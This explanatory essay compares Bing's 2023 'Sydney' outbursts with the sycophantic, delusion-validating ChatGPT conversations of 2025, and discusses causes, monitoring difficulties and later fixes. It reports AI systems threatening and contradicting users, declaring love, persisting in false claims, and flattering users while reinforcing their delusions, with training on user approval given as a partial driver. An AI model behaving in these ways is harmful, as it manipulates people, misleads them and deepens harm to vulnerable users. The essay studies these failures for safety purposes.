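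Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had the most famous conversation with Sydney on the evening of 14 February. It lasted two hours and was about 10,000 words long, according to The Ringer (2023). In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Roose said he deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and it wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

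After about an hour, Bing told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When he answered that he was happily married, Bing told him that he and his spouse did not love each other, and it kept returning to the subject no matter how he tried to change it. Fortune (2023) described Bing as swinging from cordial to mistrustful to openly in love over the conversation.

### Microsoft's explanation and the limits on chats

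Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a post about the first week of testing, acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or lead it to reply in the wrong tone. The post explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. Microsoft expected that most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the length and range of their conversation might have contributed, but he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love.

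A few days later, Microsoft announced in a second post that it had capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and its reply, so a session could hold only ten messages. The user then had to start a new topic with an empty context window. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages. It soon raised the cap to six turns per session and 60 chats a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The limit eventually rose to 30 turns per session.

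Sydney became much harder to find after the cap, but this doesn't prove that long sessions caused the problem. Microsoft also changed the hidden instructions, telling the chatbot to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to avoid discussing its own existence. Short sessions would also have helped with both of Microsoft's suggested causes, since they leave less text to confuse the model and less of the user's tone for it to reflect.

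The validating drift of 2025 could continue the Sydney episode in four senses:

- Long conversations triggered both.
- The same mechanism produced both, either because the model left its default persona or because it mirrored the user.
- The same mistake in training caused both.
- Later models learned from Sydney's published transcripts.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

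### Did long conversations trigger both?

Roose's transcript fits Microsoft's figure of 15 questions well. His 15th message introduced the idea of a shadow self, and Bing wrote about breaking its rules in reply to his 16th. But the subject changed from Bing's abilities to its hidden desires at the same point, so we can't separate the effect of length from the effect of topic in this transcript. A cap of five exchanges would have stopped Roose after he asked to see Bing's rules, well before length or the change of topic could have had an effect.

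Other hostile replies came much earlier. The threat to von Hagen was probably the first reply in its conversation, because it opens with "Hello, this is Bing" and the leaked instructions limited the chatbot's introductions to the start of a conversation. In the dispute about the film, Bing accused the user of wasting its time after about eight messages, although Willison quotes only highlights and may have omitted some messages.

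Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, failed to reproduce the strange replies by copying other people's prompts. He succeeded when he asked Bing about von Hagen, which suggests that the material Bing found on the web could matter more than the length of the chat. Von Hagen's posts supplied a story in which he was attacking Bing, and Bing continued it.

Drift did not require a long conversation in 2025 either. ChatGPT's tone changed within hours for Brooks and almost at once for Torres, and a longer history made some models safer in the replays by Nicholls and colleagues. The cases that lasted for weeks may have needed that time more for the user's belief to grow than for the chatbot's tone to change. Still, long conversations seem to have raised the risk with both Sydney and the later chatbots.

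### Did the same mechanism produce both?

The early part of Roose's transcript supports Microsoft's suggestion that the model reflected its user. When Roose asked whether it wished it could change any of its rules, Bing said no and praised the team that wrote them. Later, he suggested that its shadow self might want to change its rules, and asked it to be as unfiltered as possible. Bing then wrote that it wanted to change its rules, break them and make its own, which stated Roose's idea more strongly than he had. Chatbots in the 2025 logs often restated their users' theories more strongly in the same way.

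ChatGPT could also act like a villain when a user expected one. Its "confession" to Torres resembled the Sydney screenshots, but Jared Moore considered it sycophantic. Menacing and flattering replies can therefore both come from following the user's lead.

Mirroring can't explain the dispute about the film, though. The user stayed fairly polite and said they had always meant well, while Bing grew angrier. Bing seems to have followed its own earlier replies instead. It had gotten the year wrong, and its later replies defended that mistake in increasingly repetitive phrases. The same tendency helped sustain delusional content in the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, and ChatGPT defended Brooks's theory to him much as Bing defended the wrong year.

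When Roose asked for help buying a rake, Bing answered normally, with practical advice and links, and then went back to declaring its love. This fits the suggestion, from measurements inside open models, that the latest message sets the tone while earlier ones still have an influence.

In *On “ChatGPT Psychosis” and LLM Sycophancy*, John David Pressman (2025), who also wrote a Wikipedia article on the Sydney incident, proposes five causes of "ChatGPT psychosis". He does not argue that Sydney and the later cases were the same failure, and his timeline begins six months after Sydney, but checking which of his causes also apply to Bing gives some further support for continuity.

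The first is what Pressman calls "ontological vertigo", the shock of seeing apparent emotion from a machine that people have described as mere statistics. He knows of at least three cases in which this shock helped a chatbot gain influence over someone. He argues that models detect the user's surprise and tailor their replies to it, probably without their developers intending it. This fits the experience of Roose, who understood how language models worked and had rolled his eyes at Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who claimed the company's LaMDA model was sentient, yet had trouble sleeping after his evening with Sydney.

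Pressman's second cause is confusion about which features a product has. A chatbot that cannot search the web, for example, may write a convincing imitation of a search. Bing did something similar when it claimed to remember every conversation and then displayed an empty box.

His other three causes fit Sydney less well:

- Sycophancy is hard to find in the film dispute or in the threat to von Hagen.
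- Bing had no memory feature to carry a story from one session to the next.
- Isolation leaves a user with nobody to correct the chatbot, whereas many of Sydney's testers published their chats and discussed them with strangers.

Pressman's account therefore supports the view that the two failures partly overlap, mainly in how people react to a chatbot that seems to have feelings. He doesn't make this comparison himself; it is an inference from his list.

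In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez says she believes that the model selects a persona afresh for each token, based on which one best fits the conversation so far. An argument would then produce an angry persona, and a discussion of cosmic secrets a mystical one. On this view, Sydney and the spiral personas are different results of the same process.

This mechanism is so general that it also explains conversations that go well. A chatbot that keeps to a recipe's format or stays patient with a confused pupil is also continuing a pattern. Sydney and the later chatbots probably all followed their context, but that doesn't explain why Sydney fought with its users while the later chatbots agreed with theirs.

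The chatbots' different stances toward users are the best evidence against a single mechanism. Sydney insisted that a user had the date wrong when he was right, while ChatGPT agreed with users' mistaken claims about physics. When the 2025 chatbots were hostile, they usually took the user's side against outsiders, as when one suggested taking revenge on an AI company. A theory of persona drift has to explain the direction of the drift as well as its size, and training is the most likely explanation for the direction.

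### Did the same training cause both?

ChatGPT had been public for more than two months when Sydney appeared, and had not produced nearly as wide a range of bizarre replies. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped the training on human ratings that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. He based this on Bing's leaked instructions, which suggested that Microsoft had given a powerful new model a long prompt describing the behaviour it wanted, including replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging".

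Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, also blame the long, strange prompt. They think imperfect training to follow instructions probably contributed, as did a badly chosen sampling method (the procedure for picking each token from the model's predictions), which they blame for Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases. These explanations are all informed guesses by outsiders, but they consistently point to a model that had too little of the right post-training.

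The usual explanation for GPT-4o's flattery is almost the reverse. OpenAI had trained it extensively on what people liked. *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* quotes the company's admission that one update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Pressman points out that human ratings reward only what a user can judge immediately. If a chatbot's advice pleases someone today but leads them to lose their friends next year, the rating won't reflect that loss.

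If both accounts are right, more training on human ratings could have made GPT-4o more flattering but would have made Sydney less hostile, since raters would hardly prefer a reply that called them a bad user. A shared training cause is therefore unlikely, although this inference depends on Willison's guess about Microsoft.

Both failures could still stem from commercial pressure, by different technical routes. Willison thought an arms race between Microsoft and Google had made two cautious companies careless, and plaintiffs in the 2025 lawsuits accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's safety tests to beat Google. But fixing one failure wouldn't necessarily fix the other, and correcting flattery too crudely might even bring back some of Sydney's argumentativeness.

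### Did later chatbots inherit anything from Sydney?

Journalists, bloggers and social media users published many of Sydney's replies, and AI companies train new models on text from the internet. A commenter on Lopez's post argued that the spiral personas probably descend partly from Sydney, along with LaMDA and several online experiments with AI characters. In the commenter's view, Sydney was the first persona whose replies were striking enough for people to publish and then became training data. The commenter considered the spiral personas a more successful variant, and predicted that if companies removed them from the training data, the same elements would recombine in another form.

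Lopez agreed that the personas "didn't come from nowhere", but said that their life cycle, in which users spread a persona and take up projects with it, was new in 2025. Both claims can be true, because Sydney could have influenced ideas about what an awakened AI sounds like without having anything to do with seed prompts or manifestos on Reddit.

Milička and Bednářová provide the best evidence that newer models have learned about Sydney. They asked 12 models for children's stories about pairs of animals, most of them with a hidden message about people or AI. Each model wrote under three conditions: with no special instructions, with the original Bing prompt, and with only the words "You are Sydney". This produced about 4,500 texts, including some refusals.

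Given only the short instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a story with the near-identical repeated phrases typical of Sydney. The newer model didn't have the sampling problem that Milička and Bednářová blame for the original habit, so it had probably learned the style from published examples. The full Bing prompt worked less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that it was Claude, and Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half of the requests, although it played Sydney freely with the short instruction.

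These results show that models can imitate Sydney when asked, but not that Sydney influences them when nobody mentions the name. Milička and Bednářová present their collection as material for others to study, and the repeated phrases are only one example from it.

The spiral personas share at least one theme with Sydney. Lopez found that they often use the word "ache", apparently about having no continuity between chats. When a user asked Bing how it felt not to remember, it wrote that it was afraid of losing "more of the me and more of the you". But the question invited an emotional answer, and sadness about lost memories is an obvious thing for a fictional AI to express.

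Pressman's comments on Lopez's post suggest that such themes are older than Sydney. He and others had repeatedly found models writing about their own self-awareness in terms of recursion, weaving, holograms and the void. His examples include OpenAI's code-davinci-002, released in 2022, and Meta's Llama 2, whose pretraining data ended in September 2022, five months before Sydney's public launch. If these models produced similar material without being trained on text about Sydney, Sydney and the spiral personas may have drawn on a common source, such as science fiction or internet horror stories. Pressman hadn't seen the word "ache" used this way before, so some of the vocabulary may be new.

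Another commenter compared a seed prompt to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information because the other proteins could already take that shape. Likewise, a seed might only trigger a mystical character that the model could already play. If so, Sydney's transcripts would be less important, since later models would not have needed them.

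Some of the spiral personas' language may therefore come from Sydney, but that can't explain most of what went wrong in 2025. Training on text about a chatbot that argued with its users would not obviously teach a model to agree with them. Sydney's influence also wouldn't explain the sudden rise in reports of spiral personas in April 2025. Brooks's Lawrence talked about encryption and mathematics, and showed no sign of Sydney's resentments or the Spiral.

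### The declaration of love

Sydney's behaviour towards Roose doesn't fit neatly as either hostility or validation. It professed affection and asked whether he liked it, so it was not hostile in the way that its threat to von Hagen was. But it also contradicted his belief that he was happily married, telling him repeatedly that he was not.

In content, the declaration resembles the 2025 cases more than the other Sydney screenshots. Romantic attachment was a recurring theme in both the press reports and the Stanford logs. The declaration also developed in a similar way. Roose had spent much of the first hour asking about Bing's feelings, and had praised it for being "honest and vulnerable" with him. Before Roose mentioned the shadow self, Bing had already written that he could make it his "friend and partner and ally". The conversation had been moving towards intimacy for some time, although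 Roose described the declaration as coming out of nowhere.

Bing's behaviour after that is harder to reconcile with sycophancy. When Roose objected, it kept to the story it had started, whereas a chatbot that simply told users what they wanted to hear would have apologised and changed the subject. The Ringer's host called the result "unilaterally romantic". That phrase would poorly describe Allyson's relationship with Kael or the role-play in the Stanford logs, where users took part willingly.

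The 2025 chatbots could also persist with a story when challenged, as ChatGPT did when Micky Small and Brooks questioned it. Unlike Roose, Small and Brooks had reasons to hope that the chatbot was right. Similar persistence might therefore have persuaded them but frightened him.

That interpretation is inferred from a handful of conversations, and the way they became public may exaggerate the contrast between Sydney and GPT-4o. Testers had little reason to post screenshots of Sydney agreeing with them. In 2025, a user would probably have ended a conversation in which GPT-4o insisted on an unwelcome story, so it would never have become a public case.

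Roose's case suggests that "hostile" and "validating" are too narrow to categorize two separate failures. A chatbot can leave its default persona and contradict the user while staying affectionate. The table compares the typical features of the two episodes, but the love declaration is an exception to several of them.

| | Sydney, February 2023 | Validating drift, mainly 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Personal questions, arguments, or web pages about Bing; long chats raised the risk | Personal theories, missions or relationships; long chats often raised the risk |
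| Time course | From one reply to two hours | Tone could change within hours, while beliefs grew over days or weeks |
| Stance toward the user | Often contradicted or threatened the user | Mostly agreed, praised and added to the story |
| Memory | None between sessions, but web search could find published chats | Memory features and pasted prompts could restore a persona |
| Visibility | Users published screenshots within days | Mostly private until users or relatives came forward |
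| Remedy | Short sessions and stricter hidden instructions | Less sycophantic models and better responses to signs of delusion |

### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful experiment would test whether one intervention reduces both behaviours in the same model. Researchers could give a model one set of conversations in which users correct or criticise the chatbot and another in which they describe a growing delusion. They could then separately test activation capping, which keeps the model's activity close to that of its default persona, and extra training against sycophancy.

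If both failures come from leaving the default persona, capping should reduce hostility and validation together. If validation comes mainly from training on user approval, training against sycophancy should reduce it but leave hostility unchanged or increase it. Both explanations could be partly right, in which case capping would reduce both behaviours and training against sycophancy would reduce only validation.

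Even if an intervention reduced both hostile and validating replies, that alone wouldn't show that they share a mechanism, because a crude intervention can suppress two unrelated behaviours at once. Researchers would also need to check whether, without any intervention, both kinds of reply tend to appear when the model is far from its default persona. The case for a common mechanism would be much weaker if validating replies often came from a model that still looked like an ordinary assistant, as may have happened with Brooks.

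Sydney is no longer available for such a test. Milička and Bednářová note that outside developers probably never had access to the model versions behind it, and that the original prompt doesn't reproduce Sydney's behaviour on the versions they could use. Researchers would need a substitute, such as an open model with light post-training that sometimes argues with its users. A result from that model could show that the two behaviours can share a cause, but not that they did in 2023 and 2025.

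Researchers could test whether conversation length or subject triggers each failure by placing the same hostile or delusional exchange after 0, 20 or 200 messages of ordinary conversation. They could test the role of training by comparing copies of one model saved before and after it learned from human ratings. If the two failures come from opposite training mistakes, the later copy should be less hostile but more validating.

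Testing whether the spiral personas derive from Sydney would require training two small models on the same text, but with Sydney's transcripts and the commentary about them removed for one model. If both models produced spiral personas equally often from the same seed prompts, the transcripts could not have mattered much. A third model, trained without the spiral personas' own writings, would test the commenter's prediction that something similar would emerge anyway.

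## Why gradual validation is harder to detect than an outburst

Microsoft capped the length of Bing's chats within two weeks of opening them to testers, who had been posting screenshots of Sydney's strangest replies. Gradual validation is hard to see, and OpenAI took about five months to respond to it with a less validating default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that puzzling emails from users began to reach the company's leaders in March 2025, but GPT-5 did not replace GPT-4o until August. OpenAI was not looking for gradual validation for most of that time.

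### Before release: the April 2025 update

OpenAI's best-documented failure to catch sycophancy is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

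The company tested the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
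| Hands-on testing by staff, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's published principles discouraged it, but OpenAI had not yet made such a test part of its release process. The safety tests looked for malicious use, so they didn't cover a user who sincerely believes he has broken the world's encryption.

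OpenAI and its employees describe the hands-on testing differently. The company says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the concern never became a formal test result. Staff who noticed the problem would then have had only an impression to weigh against favourable numbers. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

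A sycophancy test would probably have caught the flattery, but it would not have made the A/B test better at detecting delusional spirals. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, about 70 users in a trial of 100,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Even if the new version harmed all of them, the average rating would barely change. Their usage might even improve the results. Brooks averaged more than 14 hours a day on his conversation, so he would have counted as a success on a measure of how often people return.

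The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was praising everything. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

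The previous version, called GG inside the company, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. That decision helps explain how Brooks's and Torres's conversations could go wrong in May, after the withdrawal. GG's timing also fits Lopez's suspicion that an update on 27 March contributed to the rise of spiral personas. But GG can't account for every case, because some users' conversations had changed earlier in March.

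### Why the warnings did not look like warnings

Anyone could see from Bing's threat to Marvin von Hagen alone that something was wrong. But when ChatGPT called Brooks's remark about physics "incredibly insightful", it might have been replying to any curious student. The praise became dangerous because of its repetition and what Brooks came to believe, and a reviewer could see neither in that one reply. Even a stranger reply, such as one about a user's past lives, could be part of a novel the user was writing.

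A user whom Bing had insulted knew that it had malfunctioned, but users who are pleased with a chatbot have no reason to report it. In March, Altman received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. He asked colleagues to investigate, but a reader who believed the senders would not have seen the emails as a warning.

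Approval ratings have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief.

Users gave well below average ratings, however, when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Many of them had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then regretted it. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that the user recognises, but someone who still believes a delusion will probably rate the chatbot highly for supporting it. The comparison is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical reply.

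Training a model on these ratings may reinforce the failure. A more carefully trained reward model might not prevent it. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into confirming a claim or making a decision for the user. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest did not substantially change how often the chatbot did either.

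Chats are also private, and OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Brooks repeatedly wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the harm to him and including excerpts from the chat. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, the replies were mostly generic or misdirected. They included advice on personalisation settings, and staff did not pass the case to the company's safety team.

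### The arithmetic of monitoring

A company could instead run an automatic detector over every user's chats. The difficulty is that the people it is looking for are rare. Take OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, and a detector that catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a million users:

- 700 show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector flags 630 of them.
- 999,300 do not, and the detector flags 9,993 of them.

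The detector flags 10,623 people and is right about 630, or 5.9%:

share of flags that are correct = (0.0007 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0007 × 0.9 + 0.9993 × 0.01) ≈ 0.059

A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of 800 million weekly users would raise about eight million false alarms a week. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 1,600 unaffected users. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

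Delusional spirals are probably even rarer, because the 0.07% includes people whom ChatGPT answered well. If the chatbot was encouraging a delusion in one in ten of the people in that 0.07%, a detector for such cases with the same error rates would be right in only about 0.6% of the cases it flagged.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the company does in response. Suggesting a break or switching to a more cautious model does very little harm to a wrongly flagged user, so a company could reasonably do either even if 94% of the flags were wrong. Calling a relative or the police on the same evidence would be indefensible.

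A second check could remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would keep 567 of the 630 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,993 wrong ones, so 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. But in practice the mistakes would not be fully independent. If the first check wrongly flagged a fantasy writer's chats, the second might well do the same.

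### Scoring whole conversations

A detector that reads a whole conversation has more evidence than one that judges each message separately. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, tried this on Brooks's transcript with classifiers that OpenAI had developed and published in research with MIT. Futurism reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the excessive validation but had not connected them to the rest of its safety work.

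Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifiers flag ordinary chats. If they flagged 20% of replies in ordinary conversations and 85% in delusional spirals, a single flagged reply would raise the chance of a spiral only from 0.07% to about 0.3%. Fifteen flagged replies out of 20 would be far stronger evidence, because an ordinary conversation would almost never reach that number by chance.

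The replies in a conversation influence one another. Someone who asks for encouragement with a novel may get agreement in every reply, so such conversations would produce many more false alarms than they would if the replies were independent.

Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs escalated as they continued. A monitor could therefore look for rising scores as well as high ones, which might help to distinguish a developing delusion from a story that was fantastical from the start.

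Scoring one conversation at a time would still miss some users. Four of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had hundreds of conversations each, most of them very short. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution called safety summaries, which are short notes a model writes about warning signs in earlier chats. ChatGPT can use them when a later chat raises a serious safety concern. Without them, a request that looks harmless by itself might get an ordinary answer. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions.

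Delusions may be harder to cover with such notes because it is less clear what to record. A statement of suicidal intent is a warning sign in almost any context, but an interest in past lives or a new theory of physics is usually harmless. A note that treated such an interest as a symptom could change how the chatbot responded to a healthy person for weeks.

Longer records also reveal more about people. Moore and colleagues limited DelusionEval excerpts to 20 messages, partly because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones. Sharma and colleagues used a privacy method that avoids some of this risk but prevented them from following a user from one chat to the next. Effective monitoring would require a company to keep at least some information about its users' mental state. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries only for a limited time and does not use them for general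 personalisation.

Monitoring could strengthen some delusions. Some users in the Stanford logs already felt watched, and a notice that the company had reviewed their chats would partly confirm that fear. Changing the chatbot's replies would alarm them less than telling them about the surveillance, but concealing the monitoring would create other problems.

### What users and families can check

Asking the chatbot is an obvious but poor check for a worried user, because the model answers from the same context window that holds the delusional conversation and tends to continue its pattern. Chad Nicholls told CBS News that he asked ChatGPT "over and over and over again" whether his project was real, and that it always said yes.

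Some replies also treat the user's doubt as a reason for confidence. A letter from 42 Attorneys General (2025) to AI companies quotes a chatbot telling a user, "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". Psychiatrists regard some ability to doubt a belief as a good sign, but the doubt no longer helps the user if the chatbot uses it to end the questioning.

Checks outside the conversation have worked better. According to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), Micky Small's second appointment with her promised soulmate was at a Los Angeles bookstore on 24 May at exactly 3:14 p.m. The prediction was precise enough for her to see it fail. When nobody came, ChatGPT again told her that the soulmate was on the way, and she confronted it. Her first appointment had also failed, so one failed prediction is not always enough.

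Asking Gemini probably worked as a check for Brooks because he described the discovery in a new conversation. A user who wants a second opinion would therefore do better to describe the idea in a new chat, without pasting in the old conversation or asking for support. It would also be better to turn off memory features, since they could bring the old story back. In an interview with CBS News, John Torous also recommended resetting a chatbot's memory to reduce the risk of becoming attached to the chatbot.

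Nicholls recognised his own situation only when he saw Brooks on television, after months of failed software tests. People may find it easier to accept that a belief is false when they hear it from someone who has had the same experience than from a relative, which is one reason former users run support groups.

Relatives usually can't see the chats, but they can see changes in sleep and behaviour. Nicholls withdrew from his family and often worked until 2 a.m., then got up at 6 a.m. An outsider might have taken this for dedication to a new business. Almost all the documented checks come from people who recovered, so nobody knows how often the same checks fail.

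### What was visible and what stayed hidden

The public noticed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 within days because the change in tone was sudden and affected nearly everyone. Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about it. Users could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used the week before, and a screenshot of a single absurd reply was enough to show the problem. In this respect, the flattery resembled Sydney's outbursts more than the gradual drift in Brooks's conversation.

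The withdrawal removed the sycophancy people had noticed and left GG, whose milder sycophancy had become normal. Some signs of the drift were public even then, since users were posting their spiral personas on Reddit, but the public didn't know which users were coming to harm, or how many. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people in mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had gone to hospital and three had died.

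Studies of chat logs also show that researchers can recognise a delusional spiral afterwards, but they start with people who have already reported harm, an advantage that a monitoring system lacks. Moore and colleagues state that they built their labelling tool to describe conversations, not to detect delusional ones. Many of its labels would also fit healthy users' chats. A high score that helps explain what happened to Brooks might mean only that the user was enjoying a compliment if it appeared in a random chat.

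The difficulty of detection only partly excuses OpenAI. It could have tested for sycophancy before April, used its own classifiers, or given Brooks's complaints to someone who understood them, without having to identify every deluded user. Even if it had done all of this, finding the individuals at risk among hundreds of millions of users would still have been hard.

### What developers changed

When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it promised to train its models away from sycophancy, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It also said it would add a sycophancy test to its release process and block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when the A/B results looked good. These were reasonable responses to the failure because they gave more weight to the hands-on testers' objections.

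OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers then suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the company set the idea aside for months. By October 2025, ChatGPT was showing such reminders.

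That month OpenAI also updated GPT-5 to recognise distress and avoid affirming delusional beliefs. It expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Its standard safety tests now include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests of replies to users who may have isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The company retired GPT-4o in early 2026.

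The commercial pressure behind the April release continued. In October 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. More users or a warmer tone don't necessarily lead to more delusions, but a company that rewards staff for daily use has a reason to overlook compulsive use.

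The 42 attorneys general addressed this conflict directly. Their letter of 9 December 2025 went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The signatories represented 38 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, according to the list in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. The demands most relevant to detection were to:

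- test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results
- recall a product if the company cannot stop dangerous outputs
- keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to increase revenue
- let independent auditors and researchers examine the models
- keep a public log of incidents and notify users who were exposed to harmful outputs

The letter warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state laws on consumer protection and defective products. Independent testing before release would have addressed the main failure of April 2025, because an outsider could have measured sycophancy without having to defend a favourable A/B result.

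Notifying users would be much harder. The Attorneys General define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. That definition could cover an invented book title as well as support for a delusion. A company that followed it literally might have to notify nearly everyone, and people would soon ignore the notices. If the company tried to notify only users at serious risk, it would face the false alarms described above.

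### Evidence that the changes worked

Most of the evidence concerns the chatbot's replies, and much of it comes from OpenAI.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, real conversations about mental health | October 2025 GPT-5 with the August version | 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards |
| OpenAI, automated test on more than 1,000 hard conversations | October 2025 GPT-5 with the previous version | 92% of replies met its standards, up from 27% |
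| Clinicians working with OpenAI | October 2025 GPT-5 with GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
| Moore and colleagues, DelusionEval | GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o | Delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies, down from 50.3% |

The rise from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier GPT-5 was bound to score poorly. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, which is more convincing, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

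DelusionEval provides more independent evidence, though OpenAI and Google helped to fund it. Its figure for delusional behaviour combines four kinds of reply, including endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient. Moore and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%. OpenAI's models therefore got worse before they improved, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

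Evidence about long conversations is weaker. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long chats. Two months later it reported more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, and in May 2026 it reported that changes to its model policies and training had improved safe replies in long conversations by 50% in internal tests. Both results concerned suicide and self-harm, not delusions. Nina Vasan's laboratory at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 much better at recognising mental health problems, but she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it still could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long chats more reliable, but DelusionEval later found that GPT-5.4 also did worse with more conversation history.

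None of these tests shows whether fewer people now develop delusions while using a chatbot. OpenAI has published no figure from before GPT-5 to compare with its estimate of 0.07%. It could produce one by running the same detection system on chats from spring 2025 that users have not deleted. Even then, a fall in users with signs of psychosis might mean only that some had moved to a more agreeable chatbot.
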